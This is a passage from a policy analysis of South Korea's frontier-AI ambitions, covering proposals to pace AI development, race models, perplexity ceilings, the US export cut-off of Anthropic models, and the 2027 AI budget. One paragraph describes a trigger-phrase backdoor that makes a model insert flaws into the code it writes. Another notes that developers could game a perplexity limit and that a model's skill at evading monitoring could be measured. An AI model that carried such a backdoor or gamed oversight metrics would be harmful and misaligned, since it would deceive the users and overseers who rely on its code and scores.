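| Lag | Leaders' horizon compared with the follower's | Follower's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 15 hours |
| 5 months | 2.6 times | 10 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 2.7 hours |

These are illustrations, not measurements of Korean models. Motif based its estimate on a general index, and a model can be closer to the leaders on general questions than on long programming tasks. But the calculation shows why "three to five months" is a larger gap than it sounds. At five months, the leader might be able to complete a job that takes a skilled programmer two working days, while the follower could not.

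A lag that stays the same in months also grows in hours. A follower five months behind trails by about 17 hours now and would trail by about 33 hours after one more doubling. To catch up, it has to improve faster than the leaders. If it doubled its horizon every 3 months while theirs doubled every 3.6, closing a five-month gap would take 25 months. Bae is right that Korea has to move fast to catch up, but it is doubtful that the country can do so soon.

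### What third place measures

Bae often cites Stanford University's AI Index as evidence that Korea has reached third place. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) reports that Bae's ministry asked Stanford to check the Korean figure and announced on 23 April that it would rise to eight. Korea is third on either count.

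Epoch AI's researchers choose the models they call "notable" by hand, for reasons such as an advance on the state of the art, historical importance or a high number of citations. Stanford warns that the list is not a complete count, and a model can be on it without being near the frontier. Korea's eight notable models include those of all five original contestants, two of which the ministry dropped in January. Four of the eight came from LG AI Research, which Bae used to run. Alibaba alone had eleven notable models in 2025, more than all of Korea.

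Artificial Analysis also called Korea a clear third on 26 August, for a different reason. It was impressed by the number of competitive Korean developers, according to Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026). Four had models that scored at least 30, including a newer Upstage model at 42, and others, such as the telephone company KT, were building their own. Outside the United States and China, no developer had scored higher than Motif and Upstage.

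Motif's model is evidence of Korea's ability. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif spent only about $15 million on computing to develop it, including experiments. The model scored higher than the best open-weight models from Nvidia and the well-funded American start-up Thinking Machines. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, concluded that Korea was second in the world in open-weight models. But American companies mostly keep their strongest models closed, and that ranking doesn't include closed models.

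In a post quoted in Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon on South Korea's 'Top 3' AI Status*, Bae welcomed Korea's third-place ranking but said the country had a long way to go before it could be satisfied. At a press conference for the government's first anniversary, he told reporters, including The Investor, that the computing power available to the project's teams was "still far from enough" to challenge frontier models.

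On 30 September, two weeks after the "speed responsibility" post, the minister wrote that many Korean workplaces were still using Chinese open-weight models and that the country had to take this seriously, as 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*. He did not say how many workplaces. He added that the project's next goal should be AI that people choose to use at work, not just a few more points on a benchmark. The workplaces' choice is easy to understand, because in August a Korean company could download a Chinese model that scored 52 and was small enough for Willison to run on his laptop, while the three teams still in the state contest had entered much larger models that scored 37 or less.

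## Should a country that is behind refuse to slow down?

Bae argues that Korea should refuse to slow down because it is behind. That follows only if a follower loses by slowing down while a leader can slow down and keep its place, which depends on who else slows down.

### Four possible slowdowns

Suppose, for illustration, a leader is 12 units of ability ahead of Korea and both gain one unit a month. "Slowing" means gaining half a unit a month for a year.

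| Who slows | Leader's gain in a year | Korea's gain in a year | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Only the leaders | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Only Korea | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Everyone | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Bae is right about Korea slowing alone, which would widen the gap by half and gain Korea nothing in the race. *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (서, 2026) reports the same warning from speakers at the National AI Strategy Committee's October seminar. But the article names nobody who had asked Korea to slow alone, and Amodei had not. At Korea's present level, his plan would slow only the leaders.

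If everyone slows, the gap at the end of the year is the same as it would have been anyway. Korea's developers take 18 months instead of 12 to reach the leader's starting level, but they are no further from the leader than before, and Bae's objection was about falling behind.

That result assumes that Korea and the leader normally improve at the same rate. If Korea were catching up, gaining 1.25 units a month to the leader's one, the gap would shrink to 9 in a normal year but only to 10.5 in a year when both went at half speed. If Korea were falling behind, gaining only 0.8 units a month, the gap would grow to 14.4 in a normal year but only to 13.2 in a slow one. A common slowdown therefore leaves a follower further behind than it would otherwise have been only if the follower was catching up.

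Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence on which rate is more realistic. It compares trends on Epoch AI's index of model ability. Since developers began training models to reason at length, the best open-weight models have gained about 13.3 points a year, against 16.6 for the best models of any kind, a ratio of 0.8. A Korean team could be improving faster or slower than the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, but a country that wants to catch up cannot assume it is already catching up.

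### If the follower borrows from the leader

The table also leaves out the effect of the leader's speed on Korea's. Followers read published research, study open-weight models and sometimes distil stronger models. Even Korea's state contest lets teams copy foreign designs.

Suppose some of Korea's progress comes from its own work and the rest from the leader's new work. If the leader slows down, the progress Korea gets from the leader slows too, but if Korea slows down, only the progress from its own work does.

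| Share of Korea's progress that it borrows | Gap if only the leaders slow | Gap if only Korea slows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 18 |
| Half | 9 | 15 |
| All | 12 | 12 |

The more a follower borrows from the leaders, the less it gains when they slow down and the less it loses by slowing down itself. This weakens Bae's case against slowing alone, but would overturn it only if Korea contributed nothing of its own.

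The table probably overstates how quickly the borrowing would decline. A leader 12 units ahead has done 12 units of work that the follower has not yet absorbed, and some of it is public. Korean developers could keep borrowing from that public work for months after the leaders slowed. But the leaders could make borrowing harder while they slow, for instance by keeping new models internal so that others cannot distil them.

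### What Korean researchers and companies expected

Two days before Bae's post, a Korean professor discussed what might happen if only the leaders slowed. Lee Seong-yeop, who teaches technology management at Korea University, told the news site iNews24 that Korean models were not yet at the level that worried the American companies. He expected a slowdown to have little direct effect on Korean development and thought it might give Korea a chance to narrow its gap with the frontier (안, 최 and 서, 2026, *美서 불붙인 'AI 감속론'…韓 "영향 제한적, 기회·장벽 공존"*).

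On this view, Korea should welcome the pacing proposal and carry on as before. Bae could have said that and kept all his programmes without needing to correct anybody's phrase.

Lee warned that weaker competition could still hurt Korea by reducing demand for data centres, and therefore for Korean high-bandwidth memory (stacked chips that sit beside AI processors). Choi Byung-ho, a professor at the same university's AI research institute, disagreed. He said alignment research also needs large-scale computing, so demand for Korean memory could even rise. Neither offered figures. Their disagreement matters because a narrower gap between models might not make up for a slump in one of the country's main exports.

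안 and colleagues cite an unnamed employee of a Korean AI developer who said that a slower race might let followers catch up. But the employee worried that safety rules designed by the leading laboratories could become a new barrier to entry if they became the world standard. 김 reports that speakers at the October seminar shared this concern, fearing that technical strength would bring the power to write the rules.

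Safety tests can burden smaller companies more, because much of a test's cost does not depend on the size of the company. If outside evaluation of a new model cost a hypothetical $5 million, that would be a tiny expense for a company that spends billions on AI. For Motif, which spent about $15 million on the computing for its model, it would add a third to that bill. The leaders could also write tests around their own products and the English language. Kang Ba-rom of Selectstar, a Korean company that evaluates AI, told 안 and colleagues that Korea needed standards that were compatible with international ones but also reflected its own language, culture and industry.

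This is a better argument for writing the rules carefully than for having none. A rule can exempt models below a certain level of ability, or a public body can pay for the tests. Kim Dong-hwan, who heads the Korean AI company 42Maru, drew a more useful conclusion at the seminar. He wanted the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to discuss safety standards, and Korea to take part while governments were still drafting them. A government that rejects pacing outright will find it harder to influence the terms.

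### Kim Sung-hoon's case against stopping together

Kim Sung-hoon, the chief executive of Upstage, opposes a slowdown even if everyone takes part. "If we stop together, we will end up crawling along the bottom," he said at the seminar, 김 reports. He argued that Korea could not be technologically sovereign while relying on a superintelligence built in the United States or China.

In the first table, a common slowdown leaves Korea 12 units behind, so Kim is right that it would preserve the present order. He considers that order harmful, and 서 quotes him as fearing that pacing would fix the gap in place and deepen Korea's dependence on the large foreign companies. But the table shows the same gap if nothing is done, so Kim also has to believe that Korea would otherwise catch up. He runs one of the three companies still in the state contest and has an obvious interest in saying so.

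Kim said Korea should first acquire AI that improves itself, and then consider safeguards and speed limits in line with global trends. But self-improving AI is what the American companies want to control, and Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". If every country that is behind may reach that stage before it accepts a limit, the limits will take effect only after the danger has arisen.

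Self-improvement could also make Korea's position worse. If a leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research, being ahead makes the leader faster. If the leader in the first table reached that stage and doubled its pace while Korea continued at one unit a month, the gap would be 24 units after a year. In that situation, a limit that stopped everyone short of self-improvement might keep Korea within reach of the leader.

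### The prisoner's dilemma

A week after Bae's post, *AI 속도조절론과 '죄수의 딜레마'* (김, 2026), a column in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, linked the debate to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. The police question two accomplices in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. In the standard version, a prisoner who confesses alone goes free while the other serves the longest sentence of all. Each therefore does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years instead of one.

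In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing down corresponds to silence and racing to confession. The comparison works only if the countries would rather all slow than all race. The gap between them cannot establish that preference, since it is 12 either way, so the preference has to come from concern about safety. People who think an uncontrolled race could end in catastrophe will prefer that everyone slows, but those who mainly fear deepfakes and data leaks, the harms Bae stressed, may see the race as a competition and not a dilemma.

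Korea also differs from the prisoners because its choice has less effect than the other side's. Suppose that slowing by the leaders lowers the risk by an amount that Korea values as much as closing *r* units of the gap, and that Korea's own slowing adds a further *k*. Korea then weighs its options as follows, with lower numbers better:

- The leaders slow and Korea does not: 6 − *r*
- Everyone slows: 12 − *r* − *k*
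- Nobody slows: 12

If the leaders will slow regardless, Korea joins them only when *k* is greater than 6. That is unlikely while Korean models are too weak to cause the disasters Amodei described. Choi Byung-ho told 안 and colleagues that Korean models could not yet escape control to steal or destroy anything. Korea's best course would then be to let others take the precautions and share in the benefit, which economists call free-riding.

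But if the leaders will slow only when the followers join, Korea has to choose between everyone slowing and nobody slowing. It should then join if *r* + *k* is greater than zero, that is, if it values the added safety at all. So the answer depends on whether the leaders make their slowdown conditional.

Amodei did make slowing down conditional, but on the size of the lead over China. This is a problem for Bae, because China is also behind the United States and has markets to win. A Chinese minister could repeat Bae's sentence about leaders and followers almost word for word. So could ministers from the countries competing with Korea for third place. *국가AI전략위 "AI 속도조절 없다"* (박, 2026) describes the committee's view that Korea has to compete with this whole group as well as chase the top two. If being behind is enough to excuse a country from slowing down, every country except the leader is excused,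 and the leader will not slow down alone.

Bae could reply that Korea is much further behind than China, and that an exception for weak models would endanger nobody. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on a different principle, under which a country is exempt only until its models become dangerous. Bae's own principle exempts a country until it catches up, however dangerous its models become before then.

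### What research on AI races adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses an early mathematical model of such a race to show how a rival affects a leader's safety. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Taking care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care finishes first. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

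A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. Suppose that there are two teams, that each can see the other's ability, and that the leader is ahead by *d*. The result follows in three steps:

1. If the leader takes care *s*, the rival can overtake it only by taking slightly less care than *s* − *d*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *d* to the rival.
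2. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival.
3. Overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so a leader that wants to stay ahead takes no more care than *d*/*e*.

With enmity at its maximum of 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can set its level of care at 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If the rival halves the lead to 0.3, the risk rises to 70%. A follower that narrows the gap makes the race more dangerous even if it never wins, because the leader has less room to be careful.

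Only the nearest rival, currently China, has this effect. In this model, Korea's efforts don't change the risk until Korea becomes a serious contender, as its government wants. More contenders also tend to make the race closer. If each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1, the best team's average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The model is very simple, with one finish line and no way for teams to make a deal, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its real-world size.

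A later paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues, 2025), argues that middle powers can neither compete with the superpowers in an all-out race nor pressure them into stopping. Their security would depend on one superpower winning without starting a war, keeping control of its AI, and then respecting everyone else's sovereignty. Miotti heads ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so the research is tied to that cause. But the reasoning does not depend on a high estimate of extinction risk, because a country that expects to lose a race has good reason to want a rule that binds the winner.

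Bae's side has two serious replies. First, no such rule exists, and a country that eased off while waiting for one would be slowing alone, which is the worst case in the first table. Second, a country with no strong models and no other leverage may have little influence over the rule. Korea does have other leverage, because AI companies everywhere need its memory chips. At the October seminar, Ha Jung-woo, the committee's standing vice chair, named two national goals, frontier AI and an irreplaceable place in the AI supply chain, according to 서. Korea could therefore keep developing its models while pressing for a common limit, though Bae did not propose that in his post.

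The effect on countries that are behind also depends on the form of the limit. A speed limit that halves everyone's pace keeps followers behind, as Kim fears. A ceiling, which lets everyone develop freely up to a certain level, allows followers to catch up. If the leader in the first table stopped at its present level while Korea continued at one unit a month, Korea would draw level in a year.

### The limits proposed in November

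OpenAI has since proposed something close to a ceiling. On 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called on laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep people in charge while companies keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the thresholds could rise as safety methods improved.

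The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text, and the higher the probability it assigns to the fragment that follows, the lower its perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. A log-perplexity of 0.7, in natural logarithms, means that the model's uncertainty is on average about the same as a choice between two equally likely fragments.

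Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies could use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He expected new transformative abilities as models reached a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. According to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), he wanted developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they could monitor AI well enough. He did not say that the limit should be between 0.68 and 0.7.

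A limit of this kind would almost certainly not affect Korean developers today, because it applies to models more capable than any yet released, and Korea's are well behind the best released models. Perplexity scores might make that gap look smaller than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from training done after the model's initial training on large amounts of text. OpenAI's scores have improved sharply since GPT-5.3, which should keep developers that are behind some way below any new limit.

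Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three weaknesses in perplexity, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises:

- It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's internal measure of ability, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
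- A developer could make its score worse on purpose, at almost no cost, without weakening the model.
- Companies might shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend.

The first weakness affects how much Korea would gain from such a limit, because leaders who had reached the ceiling could still improve. Using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov estimated that ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier as a whole, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that this figure applies directly to the leading closed models. If it did, the ceiling would work much like the half-speed slowdown in the first table, with only the leaders slowing. Korea would need about two years to close a gap of 12 units, or between a year and a half and four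 years across Ivanov's range.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up the developer's own research. The first two measures would not affect Korean developers for now. The third might, because a Korean laboratory could use American AI agents to speed up its research long before its own model was capable.

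Neither proposal is binding yet. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. They addressed laboratories, not countries, although Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The most immediate request that could apply to Korea is Mowshowitz's modest one that every frontier *or aspiring frontier* laboratory publish its perplexity scores. The Korean teams could do that without slowing down.

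A limit on AI development would begin to matter for Korea if its plans succeeded. If the leaders had stopped at a limit, a team that met the state contest's 95% target would soon reach that limit too. A Korean government could promise in advance to stop where the leaders stop, on condition that they do. Kim's plan would rule out such a promise, because he wants Korea to have self-improving AI before it considers a limit. Bae has promised that Korea's AI development will not slow, but has not said whether that will still hold once the country has caught up.

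## Does a country without its own frontier model fall behind?

No Korean company has built a frontier model, but Korean companies can use one by paying an American developer for online access. They can also download a weaker Chinese model and run it on their own machines. Bae wrote that countries without frontier AI could lose ground in industry, the economy and security. Whether he is right depends on what a country loses by using foreign models.

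### Industry

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast the models improve. In one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. A country that safely shortened its trials could gain more from an ordinary model than a country with slow trials would gain from the best one.

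Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. Most countries that grew rich by using electricity did not invent the generator.

To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose industry's gain equals the ability of the models it uses multiplied by the share of suitable work for which companies use them.

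| | Ability of the model | Share of suitable work | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the best model, adopt slowly | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Own a weaker model, adopt widely | 75 | 40% | 30 |
| Rent the best model, adopt widely | 100 | 40% | 40 |

Korea can already choose the last row, as long as foreign developers keep selling and the price is bearable.

In some kinds of work, simple multiplication understates the value of a model's ability. A model that fails at a two-day programming job may be worth very little to a company that needs the whole job done. Where companies race to be first, as with a new drug or chip design, the runner-up may earn nothing. Companies in those fields need access to the best model, but they still don't need to own it.

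AI agents might also handle much of the adoption themselves, for instance by rewriting a factory's old software, and AI's ability would then be the limiting factor again. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by frontier agents. But writing a research paper is quite different from reorganising a factory. The three also have a stake in this view of AI, because they are founding a research organisation based on it.

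The Korean government already has many plans for adoption. Financial News' *Supporting South Korea's Leap as an Indispensable Global AI Power* (2026) lists strategies for manufacturing, autonomous driving and humanoid robots, with transport and logistics to follow. At his press conference for the government's first anniversary, Bae said that Korean strategy had so far leaned towards such industrial strengths. According to The Investor, he wanted to go further because *general* AI services now require models as capable as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. That is a good reason for a country to build its own model if it wants to sell a general assistant, but its shipyards can use one made elsewhere.

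### The falling price of a given ability

Renting also gets cheaper quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level science. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

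The price of a given level of AI capability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors arrive. The table uses these rates to show what a company saves by waiting, starting from work that would cost 1 billion won on the day a model could first do it.

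| Wait | Cost at the average rate | Cost at the early rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 530 million won | 340 million won |
| 6 months | 281 million won | 116 million won |
| 12 months | 79 million won | 13 million won |

A company that can wait six months therefore pays between about a ninth and a little over a quarter of the original price. This helps countries behind the frontier as users of AI, but a Korean developer that matched the leader's ability a year late would have to charge roughly 8% of the leader's launch price, or less.

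The leading companies also sell cheap versions of their models, as OpenAI did with Luna. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) concludes that open-weight models threaten these companies less than people assume, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. The same price cuts weaken the commercial case for a Korean model that is a few months behind.

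Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to market costs, and two readers who commented on their article gave reasons. One, writing as Mira, pointed out that the cost of a finished piece of work also includes retries, checking and a person's approval, and expected that total to fall much more slowly. The other, Nils Lehr, asked how much investors were subsidising the low prices by covering the developers' losses. If investors are doing this, Korean companies that build their business around rented models may face higher prices later.

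### Growth and the chip trade

If AI could do work worth 20% of a country's output, and companies used it for a quarter of that work at 30% lower cost, they would save 1.5% of output. Doubling their use of AI would double the saving to 3%, while a better model that cut costs by 36% would raise it only from 1.5% to 1.8%. This calculation doesn't depend on who owns the model, but the figures are hypothetical, and a better model could also widen the range of work AI can do.

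If a Korean company pays 20 million won a year for an American model that saves it 100 million, the 20 million goes abroad, but Korea keeps the other 80 million no matter who built the model. After a year of average price decline, the same ability would cost the company less than 2 million. The company would probably switch to a stronger model and keep paying, though, so Korea's total bill might not shrink. Korea would also miss out on the profits and skilled jobs of a successful AI developer.

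Korea already earns money from frontier AI by selling memory chips to the companies that build it. Those sales do not require a Korean frontier model, which counts against Bae's general claim, but they do depend on how fast foreign companies expand.

Lee Seong-yeop feared that a slowdown abroad would hurt Korean memory sales, while Choi Byung-ho expected alignment research to keep demand up. Choi told 안 and colleagues that slowing development was "entirely different" from cutting investment in hardware.

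Choi's argument requires safety work to grow by as much as other research shrinks. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its computing to make models more capable, 5% for safety work and 35% to serve customers. If a slowdown halves the computing used for capability work, safety work has to grow sevenfold, from 5% to 35%, to replace the lost demand. A company that took Amodei's reasons seriously could do that, but it would be a very large change. If safety work grew by less, Lee would be right that demand would fall, unless customers used more computing.

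Customers will probably use more AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, at the upper end of an estimate that assumes cheap models. In the example, serving customers would have to grow from 35 to 65 to offset the slowdown if no extra safety work were done. Amodei did not ask anyone to use existing AI less, so his proposal does not restrict that demand.

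Falling prices may be a greater danger to chip sales than pacing. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given AI ability falls about six times as fast as the price of computing. Each year, the price of computing falls by a factor of roughly 1.5 and the price of the ability by a factor of 13. If developers' profit margins stay the same, an answer of fixed quality will need about an eighth as much computing after a year. Memory makers will keep growing only if people ask for far more answers or much harder ones. A Korean frontier model would do little to protect them from a fall in world demand, since one country's developers buy only a small part of what the chipmakers sell.

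### When Washington cut off access

Bae has better evidence on security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive use, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Korean organisations gained access two months later and lost it within days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
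|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to vetted organisations |
| Early June | Korean organisations gain access through Project Glasswing |
| 12 June | Anthropic cuts off foreign users under a US export control |
| 26 June | Washington lets approved American organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Washington lifts the control |
| 1 July | Korean partners still have no date for their return |

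*Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) names three of the Korean organisations: Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), the public body that responds to cyberattacks. The control covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version Anthropic had built for the general public with more safeguards. According to Anthropic, the US government believed someone could bypass a safeguard and use the model to look for security holes. The news site Semafor reported a further concern that a group linked to China had gained access.

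The US order applied to foreign nationals living in the United States and even to Anthropic's foreign employees (남, 2026, *美, 앤트로픽 최신 모델 전면 차단…'소버린 AI' 논의 다시 불붙나*). Korea's alliance with the United States did not exempt it, and a better contract with Anthropic would not have done so. When Washington relented, American organisations got access first. 안 (2026) reports in *美정부, '앤트로픽 AI 수출통제' 해제…韓 글래스윙 협력 재개되나* that Anthropic was still discussing how to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, and that the Korean ministry knew no more than the company had announced.

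However, the control on the public model lasted only 18 days. Anthropic opened an office in Seoul on 17 June, wanted the control to end, and said in Seoul that it expected a solution soon (이, 2026, *앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동…"수출통제 곧 해결"*). Korean customers could also have switched to another American developer, although a wider order from Washington could have blocked that too.

Korean officials concluded that the country needed its own AI capabilities. Ha Jung-woo, who had not yet joined the National AI Strategy Committee, wrote that such incidents "can happen at any time", and that Korea should keep cooperating with other countries while securing its own capabilities. Bae's first remedy after the cut-off, announced on 16 July, was a Korean cybersecurity model to be ready by the end of the year. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that his ministry would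 make it by training existing Korean models on security data.

Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, told Nam that Washington would give access only to countries it trusted, and that Korea should use its strength in chips to become one of them. He thought it would be extremely difficult for the state's foundation model project to replace the leading foreign models, but he valued the project as a way to develop the domestic industry.

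### Attackers with better models

In industry, a model that is three-quarters as good may bring three-quarters of the benefit. In security, a weaker model can be a bigger disadvantage because an attacker needs only one flaw and can choose which to use. Suppose an attacker's model can find 90 flaws in a program, and the owner's weaker model can find 60 of them. Repairing those 60 is a big improvement, but it leaves 30 that the attacker can still find. With a model equal to the attacker's, the owner could find and repair all 90.

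This is a serious argument for access to the best model. Lee Sang-jung, the head of KISA, told parliament on 15 October that Mythos had shown both that AI-assisted hacking could become a reality and what AI-assisted defence might look like (방, 2026, *KISA 원장 "AI 대전환 맞아 새로운 보안 위협 직면"*). The example leaves out some of the owner's advantages. The owner can inspect its own code before anyone else sees it, and a flaw repaired during a few weeks of access stays repaired after the access ends. New software brings new flaws, though, so the protection weakens over time.

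In early October, Stewart cited Epoch AI data in which cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Fable 5, even though models had become better at hacking. Attackers may need more time to adopt new tools, and cheap open-weight models could make adoption easier.

Basic precautions still matter. On 16 November the interior ministry disclosed that intruders had entered more than 300 accounts in the government's email system. They came through the weak networks of some local governments and exploited a flaw in the single sign-on system, which lets officials use one login for several services (남, 2026, *행정기관 업무용 이메일 해킹…공무원 계정 300여개 비정상 접속*). An intruder does not need AI to do this. A good model might have found the flaw beforehand, but somebody would still have had to check the system and repair the networks.

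### Chinese models as a substitute

Chinese open-weight models offer some protection against an American cut-off, because once a Korean company has downloaded the weights, no government can switch the model off from abroad. A company that runs the model on its own machines can also keep its data on them. On those two points, a Chinese open-weight model is safer than an American model rented over the internet.

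A developer could also train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then to insert a flaw into the code it writes. Testers might never try that phrase, and nobody can yet rule out such behaviour by inspecting a model's billions of parameters. This possibility is worth guarding against in American models as well as Chinese ones, and raising it is not an accusation against any Chinese developer. A company can tolerate a small risk of this kind more easily in a translation tool than in the software that protects a power grid.

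Korea would also depend on Chinese developers for every improvement. They can stop publishing weights at any time, and a model that nobody updates loses its value quickly while AI is advancing this fast. Heavy use of Chinese models in sensitive networks might make it harder for Korea to meet the strict security standards that Lim expects Washington to demand of its trusted partners.

### How good a Korean model would have to be

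The invented figures for industry also illustrate a Korean model's value as a backup. A country that rents the best model and adopts it widely gains 40 a year. If it loses access for 18 days and has no substitute, it loses about 2. If a domestic model three-quarters as good can take over at once, it loses about 0.5, and a domestic frontier model would prevent that loss too.

A lasting cut-off would change that judgement, because with the weaker model the country's gain would drop from 40 to 30 and stay there, while competitors with access to the best models kept the full amount. An unnamed industry official told Nam that governments are more likely to control a model's export as it becomes more powerful. If they do, Korean companies will depend on what Korean developers can build, and Bae's warning will apply to industry as well as security. One 18-day control is too little evidence to say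 how likely lasting controls are.

For now, the case for a country owning a good model is much stronger than the case for owning a frontier one, and it is strongest in government, defence and critical infrastructure. Buyers there may accept a somewhat weaker model if they can inspect how its developer trained it, which they cannot do with the Chinese models that score higher on general tests. But relying on a somewhat weaker model could be dangerous when defending against attackers who have frontier models.

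Bae has since described the two goals separately, in a post on 6 October. He said the Independent Foundation Model project is meant to help companies and researchers develop AI themselves and to spread the results through industry and public services. The frontier effort is meant to achieve the world's highest level of reasoning, with the possibility of superintelligence in mind (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "프런티어 AI, 초지능 발전 역량 확보 차원"*). Most of the benefits he promises industry could come from the first project, together with foreign models.

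A frontier model would not make Korea fully independent either. Its developers would still train it mainly on Nvidia's GPUs, and Washington already restricts the sale of such chips to China. Bae told reporters at the anniversary press conference that he wanted the government to use more Korean AI chips when it buys computing power. Until those chips can replace Nvidia's, a Korean frontier model would replace dependence on American models with dependence on American hardware. Korea's best protection against a cut-off would be the one Lim recommended, American hardware's dependence on Korean memory.

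## What is Korea spending to build a frontier model?

On 1 September 2026, two weeks before Bae wrote that Korea had no room to slow down, the cabinet approved his ministry's budget proposal for 2027. The ministry asked for 9.42 trillion won for AI, 84.3% more than in 2026 and 57% of everything the government planned to spend on AI. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, gives the four main headings:

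| Purpose | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Top-level models and related technology | 5.59 |
| AI services and their use | 1.86 |
| "Inclusive" AI, including university programmes | 1.17 |
| Data centres, robotics and AI chips | 0.80 |

Most of the first item would go to hardware. The ministry set aside 3.85 trillion won for about 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs. Another 0.8 trillion would buy about a trillion tokens (fragments of text, often parts of words) of high-quality data, and 0.025 trillion would go to training researchers. The three sums total 4.675 trillion won, which is probably why newspapers put the cost of the frontier model at either 4.6 or 4.7 trillion.

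The hardware budget comes to 385 million won per GPU, or about $286,000 at the exchange rate The Korea Herald used. A GPU alone costs far less, so the ministry is presumably also paying for servers, networking and perhaps operating the system.

The ministry would spend only a third as much on AI services and their use as on top-level models. The services spending includes 250 billion won for "AI for Everyone", through which Kakao, SK Telecom and KT will offer chatbots and agents built on Korean models to the public. Kong Jin-ho, who plans the ministry's AI policy, says this is enough to rent about 2,000 B200 GPUs and serve 10 million people a day. If a country gains more from wide adoption than from owning the best model, this split is questionable. However, other ministries control about another 7 trillion won and may spend a larger share of it on adoption.

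### One developer instead of several

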